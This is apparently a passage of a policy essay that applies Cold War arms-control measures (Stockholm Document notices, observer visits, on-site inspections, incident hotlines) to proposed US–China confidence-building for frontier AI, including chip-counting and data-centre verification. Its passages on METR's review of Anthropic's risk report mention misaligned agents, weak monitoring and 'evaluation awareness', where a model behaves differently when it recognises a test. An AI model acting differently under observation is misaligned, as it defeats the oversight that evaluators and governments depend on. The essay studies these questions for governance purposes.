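A notice could speed up the competition it is meant to calm. A government that learns of a rival's large new model may tell its own developers to hurry and test less. Leaving out methods and designs would limit the technical help a notice gives, but it would not reduce the alarm. But much of the alarming information is already public. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a loss curve that included an unreleased model, and Anthropic responded with its own on 4 December. Chinese technology sites reported the Anthropic figures within a day. A dated official notice would add little to what Beijing can already read there, and Washington would receive comparable information in return, which it now lacks. The objection is stronger for a government that is far ahead and has not disclosed its lead.

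Plans for AI training runs also change within weeks, whereas armies book training grounds long in advance. The 42 days' notice required by the Stockholm Document would often be longer than the run itself, and no developer would leave its chips idle while waiting. Notice should instead be due before the model is used, perhaps 14 days before internal use and 30 days before release. Thirty days is also the longest period of early access under the American framework. An annual forecast could cover the large runs a developer already expects, giving ranges for compute and dates. If a developer moves a run to an earlier date, its government would send a correction at once, as the Stockholm Document required for exercises left out of the annual calendar.

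Some models will change too quickly for developers to give notice of every change, because a model can be trained further while it is in use. The rule should therefore require a fresh notice when a new version clearly exceeds the last reported one on a public index that both governments have named in advance. Companies would have some room to avoid notice by delaying a model or scoring it low. Military planners could likewise avoid notice by limiting an exercise to 12,900 troops, but the CSCE rule still brought notice of larger exercises.

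## Inviting the other side's observers

A government notified of a military exercise still has to take the host's word for what it involves. The CSCE's remedy was to let foreign officers watch. Under the Final Act, the host decided whether to invite observers, which countries to invite, how many people each could send and on what conditions. It could invite only friendly countries, or nobody, without breaking its commitments.

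The Stockholm Document took away most of that discretion. In the U.S. Department of State's copy of the text, the host must invite every other participating state to a notifiable exercise with at least 17,000 troops, and to a landing or parachute drop with at least 5,000. The thresholds for notice are lower, at 13,000 and 3,000. Tanks don't count towards the requirement for observers, so an exercise with 16,000 troops and 500 tanks requires notice but no invitations, even though a neighbour would probably rather observe it than an exercise with 17,000 infantry.

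### A visit, step by step

Suppose the exercise with 41,000 troops from the earlier examples starts on 1 September 1989.

1. By 21 July, the host sends the invitation together with the notice. It encloses a programme giving the time and place of assembly, the length of the visit, the languages of interpretation, and the arrangements for lodging, transport and equipment.
2. Each invited government has 21 days to reply, so until 11 August if the host used the last possible day. It names up to two observers, who may be officers, civilians or staff from its embassy in the host country. If all 34 governments accept, the host has 68 guests.
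3. The observers travel at their own governments' expense to the capital or another town named in the invitation. The host takes them on to the exercise area. They have diplomatic immunity, and the officers among them normally wear uniform.
4. At the opening briefing, the host explains the purpose and phases of the exercise and any possible changes since the notice. The observers receive a daily schedule, a sketch of the starting situation and a map on which a centimetre covers at most five kilometres.
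5. Every day the host briefs them again and drives them out to see the main combat units of the participating divisions. Whenever possible, they also visit some units and talk to commanders and soldiers. They may ask for changes to the programme, which the host makes "if possible", and they may contact their embassies.
6. The visit lasts until the number of troops falls below 17,000 for the last time.

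The host need not invite observers to an alert exercise, whatever its size, unless it lasts more than 72 hours, and then only to the part after the first 72 hours. The host cannot allow the usual three weeks for replies, because it announces the alert only as the exercise begins. Under the document, the programme need only follow the normal rules "as closely as practically possible". Embassy staff already in the country would have the best chance of arriving in time.

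### What observers saw, and what the host could stage

Visits became much more common once they were compulsory. By mid-1985, ten years after Helsinki, the British defence ministry had sent three observers to Warsaw Pact manoeuvres, two in 1978 and one in 1979, according to a minister's answer in Hansard. The figure excludes observers from outside the ministry, and the answer doesn't give the number of invitations Britain received. In 1987, the first year of the Stockholm rules, the Pact held eight exercises that required observers and NATO held nine. Another minister reported in Hansard (1988) that Britain sent observers to all the relevant ones. Finland became the first neutral host in early 1988.

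Observers could attend about a third of the Pact exercises in the 1987 calendars and half of NATO's. The Pact's total was lower than Western experts had expected.

The host could stage a good deal of what observers saw. It chose the route and the units, and it could keep observers away from any restricted site. It supplied the observation equipment, and observers could use their own binoculars only if the host had examined and approved them. Inspectors under the same document, by contrast, could use their own cameras. A commander with six weeks' warning could easily rehearse a battalion, hide a new radio and pick the most agreeable officers to answer questions.

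The size, place and timetable of the exercise were much harder to fake, because observers could compare what they saw with the notice, and the host had to let them see the main units of every division taking part. The document also requires equal treatment, so a Soviet host was not supposed to show Bulgarian officers anything it kept from West German ones.

Observers also made it harder to attack under cover of an exercise, a tactic critics had feared in 1975. Foreign officers would have been among the host's troops, in touch with their embassies, until the force shrank below 17,000. A host planning an attack would have had to deceive them, or else confine or expel them, which would have alarmed their governments. Short alerts did not have this protection, so an attacker would have preferred to use one as cover.

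Little is public about what the observers learned. Asked in 1989 what British observers had found, the defence minister Archie Hamilton said only that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the document (Hansard, 1989). His answer suggests that the exercises matched their notices, but it is weak evidence that the observers learned nothing else, because a minister was unlikely to publish what his officers had noticed about Soviet tanks. Observation did not end suspicion. Frank's article accusing NATO of dodging the thresholds was about Czechoslovak observers' visits.

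### Demonstrations of weapons that use AI

Under the Vienna Document, a state that brings a "new type" of major weapon into service must also show it to all the other states, which can discuss it afterwards at the OSCE. Miotto would apply this rule to AI weapons, such as a self-steering armoured vehicle, and thinks states may agree because they would like to show off their progress, even to adversaries.

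That motive is plausible, but it limits what guests can learn. A government that wants to impress will choose easy ground and a reliable vehicle, and it can rehearse one vehicle far more thoroughly than 17,000 troops. The guests will learn what the weapon looks like and what it is for, which should help them recognise it later, but they won't learn how it behaves when something goes wrong.

Drafters could ask the host to demonstrate what a vehicle does when it loses contact with its operator. If the operator's transmitter is switched off, observers can see whether the vehicle stops, turns back or carries on, which a neighbour will want to know when a drone strays across the border. Some governments will refuse to show the effect of jamming because it would tell an enemy what works, but switching off their own transmitter gives away less.

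The trigger also needs to change, because a software update doesn't create a "new type". It should include the first time a state equips an existing type to navigate or select targets without an operator.

Table-top exercises on an imagined crisis require even less access. If the crisis began with an AI-guided drone entering foreign airspace, each side would learn whom the other would call and who would have to approve a reply. The players could misrepresent their procedures, and probably would for nuclear forces. Still, the exercises can cover decisions made at headquarters, which the Stockholm rule mostly did not.

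### Joint testing without the rival

National AI institutes already test models together. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, lists ten members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States), which do not include China.

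The network has published three joint exercises, the first in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part.

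The United States is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise, but it remains active in the network. Its testing body hosted the members in San Diego that December for talks on automated evaluations. The body's parent agency, the standards agency NIST (2026), writes that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

As a confidence-building measure, this resembles allied armies training together more than a visit by the other side's officers, because the institutes are comparing methods among friendly governments. They can also test models already on sale without an invitation from the developer. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network has refocused on the science of evaluation. That may make it easier to approach China, since a test method is less sensitive than a finding about somebody's model. The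 American and Chinese governments would need some agreement on methods before either could make sense of a test it watched the other perform. China wouldn't have to become a full member of the network for this, since the American and Chinese institutes could repeat one of the published exercises on each other's public models and compare the results.

### METR as a guest at Anthropic

AI companies already show outsiders more than they show the public. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents inside the companies, meaning agents that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Competitors can therefore agree to admit the same outside assessor, at least when it is an American nonprofit and they don't have to admit one another.

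METR's October review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good test of what such access adds. The report has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal one for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The extra access thus led to a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, which is some reason to believe the review was not just for show.

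The reviewers could not establish that the models were free of misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate" for ruling it out with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had only Anthropic's own document to work from, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the company's argument followed from its evidence but could not check the evidence itself, much like Stockholm observers who had attended the briefing and received the map but had not visited the units.

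Anthropic then gave outside evaluators more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. METR published the results on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

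METR got wider access but faced tighter limits on what it could publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but removed nothing from it. It heavily redacted the November companion assessment of how far AI speeds up research. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Even with full access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

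A rival government would not accept redaction on these terms. Under the Stockholm Document, host states controlled what observers saw but had no right to edit what they reported home. A company that relies on redaction to protect its secrets will therefore have to show Chinese officials much less than it shows METR.

The alternative to inviting observers is for both governments to trust one evaluator's verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that even within one country, if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether they investigated well, and companies can get away with choosing friendly ones. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. This would help with public oversight, but rival governments will want to keep some of the evidence secret, including from each other. Beijing would then be relying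 on an American evaluator's word about an American company. Under the Stockholm rules, each government could send its own observers, so they didn't have to agree on one that everyone trusted.

### Terms for a first visit

Cotra also points out that companies' claims about safety are mostly too vague to verify. The notice gave Stockholm's observers specific claims to check. An AI visit should likewise follow a notice and check only the claims in it. The terms below are for a model that its developer plans to release to the public.

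| Matter | Stockholm | A possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Exercises with 17,000 troops or more | Testing of a notified model, before its release |
| Guests | Two from each state | Two from the other government's AI institute |
| What they see | Briefings and the main combat units | A briefing on the notice, then the host's institute running agreed tests |
| Equipment | The host's, and approved binoculars | The host's computers, and some test questions the guests bring |
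| Closed to guests | Restricted sites | The model's files, code and training data |
| Report | To their own government, unedited | The same |

The host could still show observers a tamer model than the one it plans to release. If the tests are repeatable, the observers can run them again after release and compare the scores. The host would have to explain a large difference, though it would not prove deception, because developers adjust models until release. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Between rivals, repeatable tests may matter more than access.

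If a company kept a model internal, the observers would have no public version to compare it with. The terms in the table would therefore give far less assurance about internal models, which are the ones that worry rivals most.

Even an honest host may give a misleading demonstration, because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. If observers brought their own questions, the host couldn't prepare answers, but the model could still respond throughout the session as it would to a test. Observers should also ask for records of the model's ordinary work, with customers' details and trade secrets removed. The host would choose which records to hand over, so observers should at least be allowed to pick the dates.

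## Inspecting on request

Invited observers see only the exercises that a host has announced. A government that suspects a neighbour of gathering troops in secret can instead demand an inspection under the Stockholm Document, and its officers may cross the border within 36 hours of the request.

### Why Moscow refused for thirty years, then agreed

Soviet governments had rejected demands for inspection since the 1950s. Page (1990), an American colonel at the NATO Defense College, writes in *Conventional Forces in Europe* that they considered inspection "merely a cover for Western espionage activities". The fear had some basis, because an officer who comes to count tanks also sees the roads, the radios and the condition of the troops.

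The United States got round the refusal by watching from above. In Page's account, U-2 spy planes and satellites gave it enough confidence to sign the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without a right to enter Soviet territory. In 1972 the SALT I agreement on nuclear weapons recognised "national technical means" as a legitimate way to check compliance, though the negotiators deliberately left the term undefined.

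By the 1980s, watching from outside was no longer enough. Weapons had become smaller and easier to move. Many could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and it was hard to tell which from a photograph. But when the Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, dismissed inspection as "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence".

On 19 August 1986 the Soviet ambassador at Stockholm, Oleg Grinevsky, announced that his government could accept on-site inspections. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*, he offered one or two compulsory inspections a year but refused to allow checks on every troop movement outside barracks. At the end of the month Moscow sent Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, to confirm the change. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but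 Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* called this the real breakthrough, probably because the secrets inspectors would see were the army's.

Grinevsky linked the decision to Gorbachev's policy of openness, as the Los Angeles Times reported when the talks ended. A Western delegate said Moscow wanted a later conference on disarmament and knew it would not get one without an agreement at Stockholm. Both explanations may be right. Moscow also gave up little, since Grinevsky was offering a few short visits a year and the final rules let the host close its most sensitive sites.

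### An inspection by the clock

Suppose State A learns that tanks are gathering in a forest in State B, which has announced nothing. The U.S. Department of State's copy of the document sets this timetable:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start | A sends B a request with its reasons, the co-ordinates of a "specified area", where its team wants to enter the country, and whether it will inspect from the ground, the air or both |
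| Within 24 hours | B agrees |
| Within 36 hours | B lets the team into the country, then takes it to the area without delay |
| 48 hours after the team reaches the area | The inspection ends |
| Afterwards | A sends its report to every participating state |

If the journey from the border takes six hours, the inspectors leave the forest no later than 90 hours after the request. The request and the reply go to all participating states, so B cannot stall A without the others knowing.

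A must give reasons, but B cannot delay the inspection by disputing them. This is perhaps the document's cleverest rule, because without it a government with something to hide could have spent weeks arguing about whether the evidence was good enough, and A might have had to reveal how its intelligence service found the tanks.

The team has up to four inspectors, who may split into two groups and return to the area as often as they like during the 48 hours. They bring their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. B's officers accompany them throughout, and B pays for their lodging and any vehicles it supplies. For an inspection from the air, the two governments agree on the aircraft, but the inspectors choose the route, speed and altitude. One of them may read the navigation instruments at any time to check that the crew is following the chosen route.

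The specified area can be no larger than an army-level exercise would need. Inside it, B may keep the team out of military installations, vehicles, aircraft, ships and places that are normally closed, so the inspectors can count tanks but have no right to enter them. To stop B from closing off the whole forest, the document forbids it to declare land restricted if a notifiable exercise could take place there. The only exception is for installations, which must be as small as possible.

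### Three a year, shared among everyone

No state had to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state. The quota was the same for the Soviet Union as for Luxembourg. NATO's sixteen members therefore had to share three inspections of Soviet territory a year with the neutral countries and the Soviet Union's own allies. The quota rules did not exclude inspections by allies, so if Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria had each inspected the Soviet Union in January, Moscow could have refused everyone else until the following year.

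NATO could partly compensate for this by inspecting Soviet troops outside the Soviet Union. Inspectors may examine the forces of any participating state in the specified area, and the visit counts against the quota of the country where it takes place. Soviet troops were stationed in East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary as well as at home, so Western officers might see Soviet units in up to 15 inspections a year across the five countries. From 12 to 14 August 1988, four West German officers inspected Soviet and East German troops in East Germany. Soviet officers could likewise inspect American units in West Germany, though not in the United States, which lay outside the zone.

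### The first inspections

American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. By late April 1988 there had been nine. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard, the Soviet Union had inspected three NATO exercises and East Germany one, while the United States had inspected three Warsaw Pact exercises and Britain two. None had found evidence of a breach.

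One of the Soviet inspections was in northern Norway in March 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Norway learned of the demand on a Friday night and expected the team from Leningrad on Sunday morning, almost exactly the 36 hours allowed. The exercise involved 14,000 troops, enough to require notice but fewer than the 17,000 that required inviting observers, so Soviet officers could insist on seeing it only through an inspection.

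The document reserves inspection for cases where compliance is in doubt. Nine inspections found no breach, which suggests that governments also used them to practise and to look at armies they could not otherwise visit. This made inspection more routine and less of an accusation, though each such visit left one fewer for a real emergency.

Bach (1990), in *Implementing a Conventional Forces Europe (CFE) Treaty*, collected practical lessons from the inspections. The 35 states had no secretariat to keep records, so Bach, an American lieutenant colonel, interviewed officers who had taken part and drew on an article by one of them, the retired colonel Don Stovall. They recommended rehearsing on a friendly army, refreshing the linguists' technical vocabulary and choosing mature people who could work together. They also advised checking the equipment. On an early trip into the Soviet Union, a team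 was already in the air when someone realised nobody had brought film. Inspectors need photographs or recordings to avoid counting the same tank twice.

The main complaint was that the NATO countries themselves had not agreed on how to inspect. Bach reports that Soviet hosts noticed and sometimes exploited the differences between teams. Governments also had no commission where they could settle disputes about procedure.

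By March 1990 the East had made 42 visits and NATO 39, according to figures Bach takes from a NATO commander's statement to Congress. These totals include both inspections and visits by invited observers, so they do not show how often states demanded an inspection. The nine inspections in the first sixteen months amount to about seven a year for the whole of Europe, far fewer than the quotas allowed.

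### Whether three inspections could prevent a surprise

Three inspections of 48 hours each left a country without inspectors for 359 days of the year. Each inspection could cover only as much ground as an army-level exercise, while the Soviet territory subject to inspection stretched to the Urals. A government preparing an attack could hope that nobody would ask to inspect the right place, or that the quota would be used up before anybody did.

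The usual reply is that a refusal would itself be a warning. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this argument for AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND. Citing nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, they argue that if a state won't co-operate, the others can presume that it has broken the rules. The threat of inspection would then be useful even in places that inspectors never visited.

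This reply works only while part of the quota remains. Grinevsky said of inspections, "Until the quota has been used up, we would have to accept them." After the third visit, a state has the right to refuse, and its neighbours can infer very little from a refusal. Page writes that the Stockholm Document prevents states from massing forces without facing prompt inspection, but that may hold only for part of the year. A larger quota for larger countries would have helped. Bach expected the negotiators of the conventional forces treaty to adopt similar quotas, based on a country's equipment and size.

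The Stockholm inspectors had no right even to look inside a truck, but the two superpowers soon gave each other much broader inspection rights. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. In the first sixty days of inspections, according to Bach, twenty American teams carried out 117 inspections in the East, and Soviet teams carried out thirty at American sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* reported that each side could make surprise inspections until 2001 and keep inspectors at the gates of one missile factory. In the National Academies' *Challenges for the 1990s*, an official of the American inspection agency describes how the hosts took a missile out of its canister and separated its two stages so that his inspectors could measure and weigh them with American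 instruments.

In a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, Lundin argues that measures like Stockholm's helped prepare the way for nuclear disarmament. The timing is consistent with this, since Soviet soldiers received American inspectors near Minsk four months before the INF Treaty was signed. However, Gorbachev's change of policy could explain both agreements. The safer conclusion is that Stockholm let both armies practise receiving inspectors while little was at stake.

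The same official said that his agency recorded its findings from INF inspections and sent them to Washington, where others judged whether the other side had broken the treaty. French inspectors worked the same way under the later Vienna Document. In a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, one of their commanders describes his unit as "strictly implementers". This division of work would suit AI too, because an engineer can report how many chips are in a building without having to judge whether a government has complied with an agreement.

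### What the "specified area" would be for AI

Inspectors under the Stockholm agreement named the piece of land they wanted to inspect. The nearest equivalent for AI is a data centre campus, since it has co-ordinates, a fence and an owner, and satellites can find it. But a rival usually worries more about a particular training run, or a model already in use inside a company, and neither has co-ordinates. The training run for Cedar, the imaginary model in the specimen notice, used two data centres, and other customers might have rented parts of both.

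A drafter could define the area as a named campus and a period, such as the previous three months, for which the operator must account for how its chips were used. Stockholm's rule on foreign troops would carry over well. If a foreign company rents chips on the campus, its work should be open to the same inspection, and the visit should count against the host's quota.

### Horinger, watched from outside

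Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's computing capacity without visiting it.

They began with commercial satellite photographs. They used the type, size and number of cooling units on each building to calculate how much heat the building could remove, and hence how much electric power its computers could use. One part of the campus had nearly identical buildings but few cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably held no powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings could supply about 286 megawatts.

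They then looked for signs of activity. Water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that one building was running, and coloured "ghosts" around fans in another picture showed that the blades were turning. They concluded that three of the four buildings were in use.

The photographs could not show which chips were inside, so the researchers used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They counted each 910C as 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, a standard American AI chip. The total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

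The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the high figure is almost four times the low one. Its significance for a notice rule is easier to see as training time. Suppose that every chip works on a single run and that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the speed assumed earlier for a developer's chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take:

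10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or about 36 days

The same run would take 80 days at the low estimate of capacity and about 21 days at the high one. Washington could therefore be fairly sure that Horinger can complete such a run within three months, but it could not tell whether Huawei has ever started one.

The estimate also depends on information that China publishes. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the dated record behind the estimate, uses a local government announcement to predict when the fourth building will open and a reported occupancy rate to work out how full the racks are. If officials stopped publishing this information, outsiders would still see the buildings but know less about their contents.

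Watching from outside gives much better warning of a data centre's construction than of its use. According to the record, builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. That gave a rival twenty months to notice the new capacity, but a large training run may take only a month. An American adviser quoted by Bach called verification effective if it detects a significant violation "in time to respond effectively". By that standard, satellites work well for detecting new data centres but poorly for monitoring what happens inside them.

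### What four inspectors could confirm

Physical inspection is the most ready for use of the methods that researchers have proposed for AI agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", but adds that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also calls on-site inspection established, and rates it the most invasive of the methods it compares for checking where chips are. The paper suggests that these methods could later be used in international agreements.

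A visit to Horinger would quickly answer the questions that satellites leave open, such as which chips are in the racks and whether the fourth building is running. Counting every chip would be much harder. To check 113,000 chips in 48 hours, each of four inspectors would have to examine about ten a minute, day and night.

Sampling makes the job possible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking racks chosen at random for signs that someone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. If a share *f* of the racks differs from what the host declared, and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

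1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the racks are wrong, inspectors who check 60 have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent are wrong, their chance falls below half, and they would need to check about 300 racks for the same confidence. Sampling is therefore good at catching large discrepancies, which matter most to a rival. It requires the inspectors to choose the racks, as Stockholm's inspectors chose their own flight path.

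For other claims in a notice, a visit adds less:

| Claim in the notice | From outside | On a 48-hour visit | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and number of chips | Location yes, number very roughly | Yes, by sampling | Chips at sites nobody has declared |
| Compute used for the run | Only an upper limit | The operator's records | Whether the records are complete |
| Dates of training and internal use | No | Records and interviews with staff | Whether both are truthful |
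| What the model can do | No | Only if the host allows tests | Whether it is the model that the run produced |

A delay of up to 36 hours before inspectors arrive also matters more for AI. A division of 13,000 troops cannot leave a forest in that time without being seen on the roads, and the operator of a large data centre could hardly empty it. But computers can change tasks in moments, so what they are doing when the inspectors arrive is weak evidence of what they were doing last week. An AI inspection therefore needs evidence collected before the request, by equipment that both sides trust.

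### Proposals for checking the computing itself

Baker and colleagues divide this problem into four questions. Did the developer produce its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims? Do those models have the properties the rules require, such as a safe result on an agreed test? Has the operator accounted for all the computing in its known data centres? And does anyone have hidden data centres, or large numbers of chips scattered elsewhere? After interviewing 18 experts, they propose six largely independent ways to find out.

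| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Both sides must trust the chips' makers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
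| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work done, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Technical problems that nobody has solved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
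| National intelligence | Each government uses its own agents and intercepts | Other governments cannot easily check the findings |

The methods that rely on people could begin soonest. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the technical ones will probably be open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress, and they count satellite images only as a supplement. Their paper deals only with projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so its methods would cover few of the smaller runs, which keep getting more powerful as training becomes more efficient.

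Some of that progress has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, rather than putting a device on every chip. Inspectors could later check a declaration against this record. The method avoids one of the harder requirements in this field, a processor that both governments trust. But the paper does not cover undeclared computing, so governments would still need satellites and intelligence services for that.

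*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adapts the INF method of monitoring gates for use at data centres. The two sides would jointly monitor everything that enters or leaves, above all chips, and inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside. According to the paper, joint monitoring of entrances should be feasible within two years, since data centres already have fences and cameras. It cites START, a later nuclear treaty, as a precedent. Monitoring the entrances would show whether anyone had moved the chips between visits, but not what the chips had computed.

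*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the most demanding scheme, a draft treaty that would forbid large-scale training. Supervisors would check that chips run only permitted services, and might limit the speed of the connections between them so that a cluster could run existing models but not train new ones. The paper compares this supervision to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. This is arms control, which goes far beyond confidence-building measures. If a government has promised only to announce its training runs, inspectors need to be able to find a large unannounced one, and they can do this without controlling what the chips are able to do.

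### The secrets an inspection would expose

Gromyko's objection has more force for AI than it had for tanks. Soviet officers who photographed an American tank still had to build one, whereas anyone who copies a model's files has the model. Baker and colleagues therefore argue that any workable scheme must protect models, data and code, and they want devices that analyse this material without revealing it to the inspectors.

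Even a walk through the building reveals something, and a company that refused to put its number of chips in a notice will not want foreigners to count them. The inspectors could report only whether the number lies within a range the host has declared. Some checks need no visitors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes one that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. The paper rates this method as non-invasive but novel.

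The country with the most to hide has also changed, from the Soviet Union in 1986 to the United States today. The largest AI data centre is now American, and many of the methods a rival would like to learn belong to American companies. The United States spent thirty years demanding inspections, but it may now object to them as spying, as the Soviet Union once did.

Closing some areas to inspectors would make a refusal meaningful. A Soviet general could admit inspectors without showing them the inside of a tank, so he had no innocent reason to turn them away. If an AI rule gave inspectors access to everything, any company could refuse on the grounds of trade secrets, and the refusal would prove nothing. The rule should put the models, code, training data and customers' files off limits from the start, and let inspectors see the racks, the power supply and the records of how much computing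 each project used.

The quota would have to change too. Under Stockholm's limits, a state must accept up to three inspections a year, but no more than one from any single state. In a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, those limits would give each government one inspection a year. A government that used its inspection in February could not demand another until the following January. Three or four inspections each would be a better start, with at least one reserved for October or later.

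## Reporting AI incidents to a rival government

The CSCE's notices, visits and inspections cover what an army plans to do or what a rival suspects it of doing. Neither the Final Act nor the Stockholm Document obliges a government to tell its neighbours about an accident, even if its missile flies across a border by mistake. An AI incident channel would be a standing line on which named officials warn each other of serious AI incidents or ask about them. The best models for it are agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union rather than the CSCE documents.

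### Where the duty to report accidents comes from

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War on 30 September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or were interfered with, when either event could create the same risk. Each government therefore had to report unexplained events it observed as well as its own mistakes. They would use the hotline for urgent messages.

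The most useful word in the agreement for anyone drafting an AI rule is "unexplained", because it requires a government to call its rival before knowing what caused an incident, which is when a misunderstanding is most likely.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules on dangerous manoeuvres and had the US and Soviet navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through naval attachés in Washington and Moscow. Officers from both navies also met every year to review the incidents. Reporting through attachés was too slow to stop a crisis that was developing by the hour, but the yearly meetings let people who commanded ships settle complaints directly.

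In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which opened the following year. Staff on permanent duty exchanged routine notices, such as notices of missile launches, over satellite links. The centres operated alongside the hotline. Their advantage was that staff used the equipment constantly, so they knew it worked and what a normal message looked like.

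The CSCE had no rule on accidents until the Vienna Document of 1990. Under that rule, each state names a contact point for "hazardous incidents of a military nature". If its forces are involved in one, it should give the other states what information it has "in an expeditious manner". An affected state may ask for clarification and must get a prompt response. The rule sets no fixed deadline, although the same document gives a state 48 hours to answer a question about unusual troop activity. It also covers only military forces, so it would not apply to a private company's AI agent.

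The Chernobyl accident, which did the most to change governments' minds about reporting accidents, happened in the last year of the Stockholm talks. On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radiation from the Soviet plant. Moscow announced the accident that evening, two days after the explosion. In September, four days after the delegates adopted the Stockholm Document, the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that requires states to notify others "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that may affect them. AI incidents could easily follow the same pattern, with the affected country detecting an incident before the country where it began reports it.

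### The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up

The present talks began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent expected that within four to eight weeks the governments would start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The first dialogue took place only in September, as part of the trade consultations.

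On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Lonergan reports that Bessent compared this to the handling of other cross-border activity and said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency".
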